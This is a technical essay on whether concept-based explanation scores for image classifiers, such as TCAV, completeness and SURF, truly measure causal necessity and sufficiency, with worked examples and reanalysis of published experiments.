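Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, defined necessity and sufficiency in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Let x mean that a photograph shows a cushion and y that the network predicts "Persian cat", and let x′ and y′ mean the opposites. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means that the network would predict "Persian cat" if someone made sure there was a cushion. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give these definitions:

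- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Among pictures that show a cushion and get the prediction, this is the share that would lose the prediction without the cushion.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Among pictures that have neither the cushion nor the prediction, this is the share that would gain the prediction if someone added a cushion.

Tian and Pearl prove that any observed frequencies of x and y are, on their own, compatible with any value of PN or PS between 0 and 1. The conditioned measures use only such frequencies, so even a high value cannot establish that a concept is a necessary or sufficient cause.

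An experiment can supply what is missing. Take 100 pictures of Persian cats on cushions and 100 pictures of other animals without cushions, and suppose that the shape network and the cushion network both label all 200 correctly. Then P(y), P(x, y) and P(x′, y′) are all 0.5. Now someone edits the cushions out and runs both networks again. Tian and Pearl show that the two kinds of data together give the limits

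(P(y) − P(y_x′)) / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ (P(y′_x′) − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)

or the range from 0 to 1 where that is tighter. The shape network still predicts "Persian cat" for half of the pictures, so P(y_x′) = 0.5 and both limits are 0. The cushion network no longer predicts it for any, so P(y_x′) = 0 and both limits are 1. The cushion is thus never a necessary cause for one network and always one for the other, although their original predictions were identical.

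Frequencies are enough to calculate PN if nothing else influences both the concept and the prediction, and adding the concept never prevents the prediction. PN then equals (P(y|x) − P(y|x′)) / P(y|x), a formula epidemiologists use to estimate what share of the cases among exposed people is due to the exposure. In the cushion example, it gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for both networks, which is wrong for the shape network. The first condition fails there because cushions and Persian cats appear together, and it will fail in most collections of natural photographs for similar reasons.

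The cat-and-wolf test also relies on a symmetry that causal necessity and sufficiency lack. All Persian cats are felines, so "feline" is necessary for "Persian cat" and "Persian cat" is sufficient for "feline". This one relation gives the test the right answers for both of its scenarios. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that x can be a necessary cause of y without y being a sufficient cause of x. A hierarchy therefore can't supply the right answers for a causal version of the test.

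Measuring PN and PS for an image classifier requires altered pictures, which are hard to produce. Running the network on them is easy because its output depends only on the pixels. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) uses an image generator to produce the pictures, for instance to estimate how often making a person balder would turn a positive decision into a negative one.

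Besides the classifier, the method in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* requires a mapping from concepts to images and a causal model of how the concepts affect each other, because changing one concept may change others that depend on it. Both the mapping and the causal model can be wrong. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on confounded pictures may reproduce the confounding, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles.

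Goyal and colleagues assume that an experimenter can change one concept and leave the others as they are, and they note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. It also fails when labels are nested. Removing "feline" from an image also removes "Persian cat", so the experimenter has to decide what replaces the cat. Replacing it with a wolf and replacing it with an empty cushion are different interventions, and the cushion network would respond to them differently if the wolf came with its own background. A causal score for "feline" is therefore well defined only if the replacement is specified.

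### What the measures can fairly claim

Feng and colleagues offer the cat-and-wolf test as a "proof of concept" that validates the meaning of their scores. Every accurate network passes, but that isn't a flaw for this purpose, because the test checks the scores on a case where the correct result is known. If a network's predictions are mostly right, a low necessity score for "feline" would point to a mistake in the formula, the labels or the code.

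Using the words "necessary" and "sufficient" is also defensible. Watson and colleagues define the two probabilities as P(c = 1 | f = y) and P(f = y | c = 1), where f is the model's output. These are the conditioned measures on a scale from 0 to 1. They reject a claim by Galhotra and colleagues, who apply Pearl's definitions to tabular data, that non-causal uses of the terms are "incorrect and misleading". In their framework, the same formulas can have a logical, probabilistic or causal reading, depending on where the data come from. If someone added cushions to randomly chosen photographs, the share of those pictures classified as "Persian cat" would measure an effect of the cushion, whereas the same share among photographs that already contained cushions measures only an association.

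Feng and colleagues say they aim to quantify a concept's influence on a model's predictions, and they describe detecting concepts that affect the prediction. Neither the formulas nor the cat-and-wolf test supports that wording, because a concept with no influence can get the highest score.

They also argue that their measures suit proprietary models, whose owners don't reveal the weights or activations. This is an advantage over methods that need gradients, but causal tests are still possible without the internals, because anyone who can submit pictures to a model can submit altered ones. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reports algorithms that compute sufficient and necessary causal explanations without access to a model's internals, in about six seconds per image for a standard network. Someone who has only a stored list of predictions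 and can't query the model again can't run these tests. They can still find associations between concepts and predictions, and the conditioned measures are a reasonable way to summarise them.

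## Do TCAV and the completeness score measure necessity and sufficiency?

Feng and colleagues argue that two older methods already measured much the same things as their own scores. They prove one theorem linking TCAV to necessity and another linking the completeness score, which is computed for a whole set of concepts, to sufficiency. If these links held in practice, a class hierarchy would supply known answers for the older methods too. But the TCAV theorem applies only when the images of a class have nearly identical representations in the network's last layer, and the completeness theorem describes a score that is as high for "wolf" as for "feline" when the prediction is "Persian cat".

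### From example pictures to a TCAV score

Kim and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept's side. The CAV, v, has length 1.
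4. For each picture x with the class label k, the user computes how fast the logit z_k changes when the activations a(x) move along v. This rate is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇z_k(a(x)) · v, where ∇z_k lists how fast the logit changes with each activation.
5. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the rates are (2, −1) for one zebra picture and (1, −1) for another, then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 for the first and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the second. Only the first picture counts, because its S is positive.

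Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score describes how the logit changes after a small push towards "striped". It doesn't measure whether the zebra pictures show stripes, which is what the class-conditioned measure averages. It also ignores the size of the change, although Kim and colleagues note that another metric could take this into account. A 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues, co-written by Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, says that TCAV only shows whether a concept is "related" to the prediction. This is a weaker claim than the one Feng and colleagues make.

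### The theorem that links TCAV to necessity

Feng and colleagues prove their result for a simplified setting. They use only the last layer and scale each picture's activations g(x) to length 1. The predictor says yes when w · g(x) exceeds a threshold θ, where the weight vector w also has length 1. The concept value is c(x) = g(x) · v, so it comes from the network's activations and not from a human label. They also replace the share of positive signs with the average of S(x), which they call TCAV_con. If θ ≥ 1 − ε²/8 and there are enough examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

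|E[c(x) | h(x) = 1] − TCAV_con| < ε

The last layer is linear, so S(x) = w · v for every picture. Every picture that gets the prediction satisfies w · g(x) > θ. Since w and g(x) have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2w · g(x), which this bound makes less than ε²/4. So g(x) lies within ε/2 of w, and g(x) · v lies within ε/2 of w · v. The other half of the margin covers the error from estimating the average concept value on a sample.

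The theorem asks for 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² examples, but the version of Hoeffding's inequality that Feng and colleagues quote requires 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² for a margin of ε/2. At ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 2,400 examples instead of 600. The slip is harmless because the theorem doesn't need a sample at all. TCAV_con is the constant w · v, and every concept value in the class is already close to it, so the true average must be too. Without the sampling step, the same argument gives

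|E[c(x) | h(x) = 1] − w · v| ≤ √(2(1 − θ))

For a margin of 0.1, this lowers the required threshold from 0.99875 to 0.995.

Even the lower threshold is very strict. For vectors of length 1, w · g(x) is the cosine of the angle between them, so a threshold of 0.99875 means that every picture that gets the prediction lies within about 2.9 degrees of w. At 0.995, the limit is 5.7 degrees. Feng and colleagues' condition is strict even for a margin close to 1, half of the range from −1 to +1, because the pictures must still lie within 29 degrees of w.

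A network such as ResNet-18 is unlikely to produce activations that point in nearly the same direction as w, because the activations that enter its last layer can't be negative but the weights can. If negative weights made up half of the squared length of w, no picture's activations could get closer to w than 45 degrees. ResNet-18 also fails other conditions. It doesn't scale its activations to length 1, although CLIP does, and it predicts whichever of 1,000 classes has the highest logit instead of comparing one logit with a fixed threshold.

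When the angles are wider, the two scores can disagree completely. Suppose all pictures of a class lie 40 degrees from w, and v lies 100 degrees from w on the same side. The pictures are 60 degrees from v, so their concept value is cos 60° = 0.5. But w · v = cos 100° ≈ −0.17, so the averaged TCAV score is negative and the published score is 0.

The reason is that the two scores describe different parts of the logit. Splitting the activations a into a part along v and a remainder r gives

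w · a = (w · v)(a · v) + w · r

TCAV uses w · v, which is how strongly the class responds to the concept direction, while the class-conditioned measure in the theorem uses a · v, which is how much of that direction the picture contains. The theorem requires a and w to be nearly the same vector, which makes the two measures agree.

The theorem also can't produce the correct scores in the cat-and-wolf test. "Feline" is necessary for all 13 cat classes, so it should score +1 for each. But g(x) · v equals 1 only if g(x) and v are identical. Scores of +1 would therefore require all pictures of Persian cats, tigers and the other cats to have the same activations, and the last layer couldn't tell them apart.

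### Why the score is 0 or 1 at the last layer

The published TCAV score behaves even less like a measure of necessity in this setting. If S(x) = w · v for every picture, its sign is also the same for every picture, so the share of positive signs is 1 when w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for any layer from which the logits are a weighted sum plus a constant. The score doesn't depend on the class pictures, so the score for "Persian cat" would be the same on photographs of sailboats. It therefore can't measure necessity here, because necessity concerns the pictures that get the prediction.

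Published scores can still fall between 0 and 1 because researchers average over many CAVs. Aslam and colleagues trained 30 per concept. In one experiment with InceptionV3, an image classifier, the average score at the layer just before the final pooling step was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 ones and 14 zeros would give. Pooling only averages activations, so the theorem applies to this layer too. The 0.533 therefore means that the sign differed between CAVs, not that about half of the pictures responded to the concept.

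The same experiment shows that a concept can have a high TCAV score without being necessary. The networks classified people as blond or not blond in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie. At the pooling layer, "necktie" had a TCAV score of 1 for the class "not blond" in all three networks. But many dark-haired people wear no tie, so a tie isn't necessary for that prediction. If ties are much more common among people who aren't blond, a tie is strong evidence for "not blond", which makes it closer to a sufficient condition.

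Based on their theorem, Aslam and colleagues propose saving time by computing the score once at the penultimate layer, whose activations enter the final weighted sum, and using it in place of the scores of nearby earlier layers. To test this, they measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two layers' TCAV scores, averaged over the concepts. They also compared two ways of finding the CAV. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary according to the examples closest to it, while SignalCAV takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets. The table shows the agreement on ImageNet, where they tested the concept "stripes" on several animal classes, including zebra and tiger.

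| Steps before the penultimate layer | ResNet-50, SignalCAV | ResNet-50, SVM | InceptionV3, SignalCAV | InceptionV3, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.540 | 0.438 | 0.722 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.443 | 0.665 | 0.810 |

The perfect agreement in the first row is expected because pooling is an average. If both layers use the same pictures, the difference between two sets' average activations moves the logit in the same direction before and after pooling. In earlier layers of ResNet-50, agreement with SignalCAV fell to 0.244, so the scores differed by about 0.76 on average. Agreement was higher on several of the smaller datasets, including CelebA, where it was 1.000 at all five layers of both networks with SignalCAV. Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for ImageNet, although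 SignalCAV gave more stable scores there. In ResNet-50, SignalCAV's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.134 for the SVM.

The shortcut reduced computing time on CelebA by 13 to 32%, depending on the layer and network, because it doesn't use the class pictures. For the same reason, it is useful for approximating TCAV near the end of a network but can't bring TCAV closer to measuring necessity.

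### How the completeness score works

TCAV rates one concept at a time, so several concepts can have high scores and still leave out most of what determines the prediction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, address this by asking how well a set of concepts can stand in for the network's activations. Their method works as follows:

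1. Represent each concept as a direction of length 1 in the activation space of a chosen layer.
2. For each part of the picture, multiply its activations by each concept direction to get a concept value, and set values below a threshold to zero.
3. Train a decoder, a small network with 500 hidden units, to turn the concept values back into activations.
4. Feed the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers of the original network and record how often the predicted class is correct.

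The completeness score compares this accuracy with the original network's, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, a_r, from both:

η = (accuracy from concepts − a_r) / (accuracy of the network − a_r)

One network that Yeh and colleagues examined classified 50 kinds of animals with 90% accuracy. If the decoder reached 72% accuracy using a set of concepts, and random guessing reached 2%, the completeness score would be (0.72 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.80. A score of 0 means that the decoder is no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that it is as accurate as the original network.

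Yeh and colleagues call such a set "sufficient" in the statistical sense. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data relevant to some question. Likewise, the concept values are sufficient if they determine the output, whether a concept's presence is evidence for the class or against it. In the cat-and-wolf test, by contrast, a concept is sufficient if the model makes the prediction whenever the concept is present.

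Their example of a case that needs the score is a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its yes-or-no concepts are present. Each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. With two concepts, knowing only one leaves a 50% chance of guessing the output, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0 and the pair has a completeness of 1. To calculate the TCAV score for the first concept, the model can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose rate of change with x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. This rate is +1 when only the first concept is present and −1 when only the second is, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which the significance test treats as no relation.

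Yeh and colleagues rate each concept in a set using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the completeness score over all the orders in which the concepts could join the set. Each of the two concepts in the example gets 0.5, because it adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second.

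They also searched for concepts by training the directions to raise completeness. In a synthetic testbed, each picture contained up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. People looked at example patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes from this method's concepts, but an average of 2.75 to 3.9 from those of four other methods.

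A high contribution to completeness doesn't imply a large causal effect. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and added typical phrases for each concept to the test reviews. Phrases for the first concept, which criticised the film directly, lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases for the second, which were more mildly negative, lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept contributed more to completeness, with a Shapley value of 0.306 compared with 0.280 for the first. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps the decoder with weakly negative reviews that the first concept misses.

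### The theorem that links completeness to sufficiency

Feng and colleagues again simplify the setting. They consider one yes-or-no concept and one yes-or-no prediction, replace the true labels with the model's predictions, and leave out the chance correction. The decoder then tries to recover the prediction from the concept alone. Its best possible accuracy is

R = ½ + ½ ( |E[h | c = 1]| · P(c = 1) + |E[h | c = −1]| · P(c = −1) )

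The decoder has only two possible inputs, so it must give one answer to all images with the concept and one answer to all images without it. The best answer for each group is the more common prediction in that group. If the average prediction in a group is m, the more common prediction covers a share (1 + |m|)/2 of that group. Weighting the two shares by group size gives the formula.

The link to sufficiency is based on the concept-conditioned measure, E[h | c = 1]. But the formula takes the absolute value of this measure, so a concept that always rules the class out counts as much as one that guarantees it. The formula also adds a term for images without the concept, which are the majority for most concepts.

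A perfect classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with equal numbers of images in each, shows the effect. When the prediction is "Persian cat" and the concept is "feline", only one of the 13 feline classes is the Persian cat. The decoder is therefore most accurate if it always answers "no", even for felines, which is wrong for one class in 1,000. The same is true when the concept is "wolf", so both concepts get 0.999.

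When the prediction is "feline" and the concept is "Persian cat", the decoder can output "yes" for Persian cats and "no" for everything else. It then misses the other 12 cat classes and scores 0.988. When the concept is "wolf" instead, it misses all 13 cat classes and scores 0.987.

| Prediction | Concept | Accuracy from the concept | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Score after correcting for that baseline |
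|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | feline | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Persian cat | wolf | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| feline | Persian cat | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.077 |
| feline | wolf | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0 |

A sufficiency score should be high only in the third row, but the uncorrected accuracy is high in all four rows. In the third row, the two terms in the formula's brackets add up to 0.976, of which 0.975 comes from images without the concept.

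The chance correction helps only with the right baseline. If a_r is the accuracy of a coin toss, "Persian cat" scores 0.976 and "wolf" 0.974 for the prediction "feline", which is hardly an improvement. Yeh and colleagues say that a_r should make the lowest possible score 0. A decoder can always ignore the concept and give the most common answer, so a_r should be the accuracy of that answer. The table uses this baseline, which lowers the scores in three rows to 0. But "Persian cat" then scores only 0.077, although it is fully sufficient for "feline" and should score close to 1.

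The value 0.077 is 1/13, the share of felines that are Persian cats. The class-conditioned measure, which Feng and colleagues link to necessity, is based on this share. Yeh and colleagues' separate score for a single class tends to behave the same way, because it uses only images of that class. For "feline", a decoder given only the concept "Persian cat" recovers the same 1/13 of the images.

A yes-or-no concept is fully complete only if both its presence and its absence determine the prediction. If the prediction varies, the concept must then be either necessary and sufficient for the prediction or present exactly when the prediction is absent. "Not a cat" is therefore as complete an explanation of the prediction "cat" as "cat" is.

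The original score isn't designed for single concepts. Given one yes-or-no concept and 1,000 equally common classes, a decoder can name only two classes, so it is right for at most two images in 1,000. After the correction for chance, "feline" and "wolf" would both score about 0.001. A full score would require at least ten such concepts, since nine have only 512 combinations of values. Feng and colleagues' version deals with one concept, so it doesn't require training a decoder, but it also no longer tests whether a set of concepts explains the model.

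### Rebuilding the whole output

Completeness also has problems when used for whole sets of concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CVPR 2026) object that the decoder can perform calculations that the explanation doesn't show. A reader can't carry out these calculations from a list of concepts and their importances. The score also ignores the stated importances and checks only the predicted class, so an explanation can get every other class wrong without lowering its score.

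Their alternative, called SURF, uses no trained decoder. It rebuilds each logit as a weighted sum,

ẑ_i = Σ_k α_ik · p_ik

where p_ik is the value of concept k in the explanation of class i, and α_ik is its stated importance. SURF then compares all the rebuilt logits with the real ones. It also turns both into probabilities and measures how much of the probability is on the wrong classes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

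To compare the two approaches, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a dataset of about 100 categories. The perfect explanation copied the last layer, using each class's weight vector as a concept and the vector's length as that concept's importance. They made a second explanation by randomising the importances, and a third by randomising the concepts as well. The table shows averages over ten runs.

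| Explanation | Same class as the network, completeness-style decoder | Same class as the network, SURF | Misplaced probability, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The completeness-style test rated the random concepts far above the perfect ones. The random concepts' high score is consistent with the definition of completeness, which depends only on whether a decoder can recover the class. Many random directions together can preserve most of the information in the activations, even though none of them means anything to a person. The perfect explanation should have scored higher than 9%, because the class weight vectors contain everything needed to recover the logits and the definition assumes the best possible decoder. The low score suggests that training failed to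 find a good decoder. The experiment is also not an exact test of the original score, because Kumar and Ahuja's formula gives the decoder only the concepts of one class at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues decode all concepts together.

The middle row supports the objection to checking only the predicted class. With random importances, SURF's weighted sum still gave the same predicted class as the network for 97.5% of the images, but most of the probability was assigned incorrectly.

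Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to represent each activation with only a few directions, did best on Caltech-101, misplacing 0.195 of the probability on average. ICE, a method that splits activations into additive parts, picked the network's class for 98.9% of the images but misplaced 0.628. Yeh and colleagues' method misplaced 0.882 and picked the network's class for only 6.3%. They trained their concepts for use with a decoder, so a plain weighted sum puts their method at a disadvantage. But a weighted sum is closer than a decoder to what a reader can do with a list of concepts and importances.

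SURF rates an explanation as a whole and doesn't measure whether "feline" is necessary or sufficient for "Persian cat". It works only at the last layer, where the logits are weighted sums. The explanation that gets a perfect result is a copy of that layer's weights, which describes the calculation exactly but contains no concept a person would recognise.

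## Does a “dog” direction inside the network raise the scores of dog breeds?

In the only direct test, a small step along a "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a CAV for "dog" and calculated how a step along it changes each of a network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs. As in the cat-and-wolf test, the class hierarchy supplies the expected answer, but here the score also depends on how the network responds to a change, not only on what it predicts. This test's weak point is the CAV, which may represent fur, lawns or a style of photograph as much as dogs.

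### One direction and 1,000 classes

The network is a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the activations from an early block of its last stage, about 100,000 numbers per picture. Their dog pictures come from Broden, a collection of datasets in which people labelled and outlined objects. They train a linear probe on 50 pictures with a dog and 50 without, and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the CAV. For comparison, they compute CAVs in other ways, for example from the difference between the two sets' average activations or with a probe that has to match the dog's outline.

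Because ImageNet has so many dog breeds, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues assume the network contains a general "dog" direction, which should raise the scores of the dog classes relative to the others. If the test fails, either the network has no such direction or the probe has missed it.

The score used by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues differs from the original TCAV score in two ways. Kim and colleagues use pictures of the class, such as zebras, and count how often a step towards the concept raises that class's logit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use pictures of the concept, so they score all 1,000 classes on dog pictures, and they count how often the step raises the class's probability. The score for "toaster" is therefore the share of dog pictures in which a step towards "dog" makes "toaster" more probable. Using the same pictures for every class makes the scores easy to compare, but the score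 for "beagle" no longer describes the pictures that the network classifies as beagles, which are the ones that matter for necessity.

Scores peak clearly at the dog breeds for every type of CAV. Across the classes, the scores from different types rise and fall together, differing mostly by a small constant. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, all of the methods capture something of the concept. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a misleading feature of the dog pictures could affect every method in the same way.

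There is also a smaller bump for primates. Forcing the probe to give a feature the same weight everywhere in the picture shrank this bump and brought the scores closer to 50% overall. Cats and bears are closer to dogs in the tree than primates are, so the bump probably reflects something that photographs of dogs and primates share, such as faces or fur.

The choice of layer matters more than the type of CAV. Most layers gave similar results, but several late ones showed no clear peak for dogs. Raising the number of training examples, from 50 to 500 in one comparison, helped only slightly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the CAVs at these layers are poorly aligned with the concept, since probes usually classify more accurately in later layers. If so, choosing the layer with the most accurate probe could mean picking one where the test fails.

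Anyone repeating the test has to check whether a paper numbers the ImageNet classes from 0 or from 1. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues start from 1, which puts the dog breeds at 152 to 269 and the cats at 282 to 294. *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn visual categories, starts from 0 and puts the dogs at 151 to 268. The numbering that Feng and colleagues use for their cats also starts from 0, as does the table in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), which has the Mexican hairless, a dog, at 268 and the timber wolf at 269. Applying the range 152 to 269 to a list that starts from 0 would leave out the Chihuahua and count a wolf as a dog. Both dog ranges contain 118 classes, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give 117 breeds, which is the difference between the end points.

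### Why 70% and not 100%?

Probabilities have to add up to one, so the classes compete. Let p_k be the probability of class k, and let s_k be the rate at which its logit changes along the CAV. The probability then changes at the rate

p_k · (s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j)

The sum is the average rate of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. A class becomes more probable only if its logit rises faster than this average.

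Suppose the network gives a picture a 60% probability of "beagle", 30% of "basset" and 10% of "tabby", and a step along the "dog" direction changes their logits at rates of 2, 1 and −1. The average of these rates, weighted by probability, is 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.4. The beagle's probability rises at a rate of 0.36, but the basset's falls at a rate of 0.12 because its logit rate of 1 is below the average. The total probability of a dog therefore rises at a rate of 0.24, yet only one of the two breeds counts as a success. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog breeds before taking the step would avoid this problem.

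Competition between breeds can keep the average below 100% only if their logits rise at different rates. An ideal dog direction would raise the logits of all breeds equally and leave all other logits unchanged. If the dog breeds have a total probability P in a picture and their logits rise at a rate of 1, the probability-weighted average rate across all classes is P. Every breed then gains probability because its rate of 1 is above that average, and every other class loses probability because its rate of 0 is below it. The ideal scores are therefore 100% for dogs and 0% for everything else.

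Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead expect a score of about 50% for a class to which the concept is irrelevant. A random direction would also score roughly 50%, but a direction that strongly favoured dogs would push the other classes well below that on any picture where the network already detects a dog. On other pictures, the breeds have little probability to take from each other. Since most other classes stay near 50%, competition between breeds probably explains only part of the gap between 70% and 100%. The rest of the gap suggests that the CAV favours dogs weakly or inconsistently.

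A score based on probabilities has the advantage that it can take values between 0 and 1 in the last layer, because the weighted average still varies between pictures. The original TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 in that layer.

### What a small step can show

Unlike the conditioned measures, a test inside the network can in principle tell the shape network from the cushion network. A step along a "face" direction would raise the logit for "Persian cat" only in the shape network. The dog test concerns how the output changes when something inside the network changes, so it is closer to an intervention than a comparison of labels and predictions is.

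The change is very small, however, so it doesn't show what would happen if the concept were removed. Suppose the logit for "beagle" is 8 higher than that for the next class, "tabby", and the dog component of the activations accounts for 3 of this lead. A small step towards "dog" raises the "beagle" logit in every such picture, so the score is 100%. But removing the whole component still leaves "beagle" ahead by 5, and the prediction stays the same. If the next class is "basset" instead, the component may support both breeds equally, in which case the choice between them depends on concepts on which they differ.

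A concept can also appear irrelevant when the prediction depends on it. If the logit stops rising once the network has detected enough of a dog, moving further along the "dog" direction doesn't change the logit, even though without the concept the network would no longer predict the breed. The sign of the slope therefore doesn't establish either kind of necessity.

The test also depends on the probe. If cats' faces and cushions always appear together in the example pictures, a probe trained on the cushion network may find a cushion direction, which the researcher will label "cat". Steps along that direction would raise the "Persian cat" score as expected, and the network would pass the test. TCAV therefore measures the direction's influence on the score, at least for small steps, but the direction may be labelled with the wrong concept.

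### What a probe learns from dog pictures

Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately its probe recognises new pictures of the concept. To test whether this is a good check, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to train accurate probes on pictures that didn't show the concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on pictures with and without horses. They then collected 50 pictures without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.

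They repeated this for 148 kinds of object, including dogs. They tested both probes on new pictures, half of which showed the object. The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

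Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. The accuracy figures do show that a good score can't establish what a probe has learned. The similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence because the procedure partly guarantees it. The first probe was trained on images of horses, and the second probe's positive examples were chosen by how far their activations lie on the first probe's "horse" side. The second probe is therefore likely to point in a similar direction, whatever the first one has learned. This selection also gives the second probe some information about horses, so 74% isn't the accuracy of background cues alone.

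The false positives for "dog" suggest that the probe responds to features of living animals, such as fur and eyes. These are part of what a dog looks like, so a probe that uses them has learned a concept that is too broad, rather than a background feature such as the lawn. An "animal" direction should raise the scores of cats and monkeys as well as dogs, while a "lawn" direction could raise the score of any class often photographed on grass.

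In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of the background by cutting the labelled objects out of the test pictures and placing them on random backgrounds that didn't contain the concept. They also calculated how much of the evidence for the concept came from inside the object's outline. The table shows averages over five runs with 50 training examples. In the "pooled" versions, a feature has the same weight wherever it appears.

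| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Matched to outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Matched to outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The ordinary probe was hardly better than guessing when objects were shown without their usual background. Some of the drop may come from the artificial pictures, which probably produce unusual activations. But the probe matched to outlines lost only about four percentage points on the same kind of pictures, so most of the ordinary probe's drop probably comes from its reliance on backgrounds. The last column needs more caution because an object may fill as little as 1% of a picture, which leaves far more room for evidence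 outside it.

Heat maps of individual probes showed similar patterns. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and plants, and the one for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because outdoor photographs show sky there. The results for "dog" were more encouraging. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that matched its CAV as closely as possible, eyes and snouts emerged as the CAV was trained on more examples.

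### Could lawns pass the hierarchy test?

A CAV based on backgrounds could produce a peak for dog breeds if the dog pictures that train the probe shared a background and the network had learned to associate that background with dog breeds. Both are plausible, because people photograph dogs of every breed in similar places, such as lawns and sofas. The score counts only whether a probability rises, so a weak association between grass and dogs would count as much as a strong response to a snout.

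A direction that represents only "lawn" should also raise the scores of classes such as "lawn mower" and "croquet ball". These would be easy to miss in a chart of 1,000 scores with a moving average, because they are scattered among tools, toys and other objects, while the dog breeds are next to each other in the list and form a broad peak. So besides checking that the score is high for dogs and low for everything else, the tester also needs to examine classes that share the suspected background but not the concept, and breeds that people usually photograph elsewhere, such as sled dogs on snow.

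Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, that CAVs also depend heavily on the dataset their training pictures come from. They studied a network that classifies scenes and trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one with pictures from ADE20k and one with pictures from Pascal. The probes ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it quite well, with an average score of 92.0 out of 100 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal. But the two CAVs for a concept were almost unrelated, with an average similarity below 0.1 and a similarity of −0.024 for "rock".

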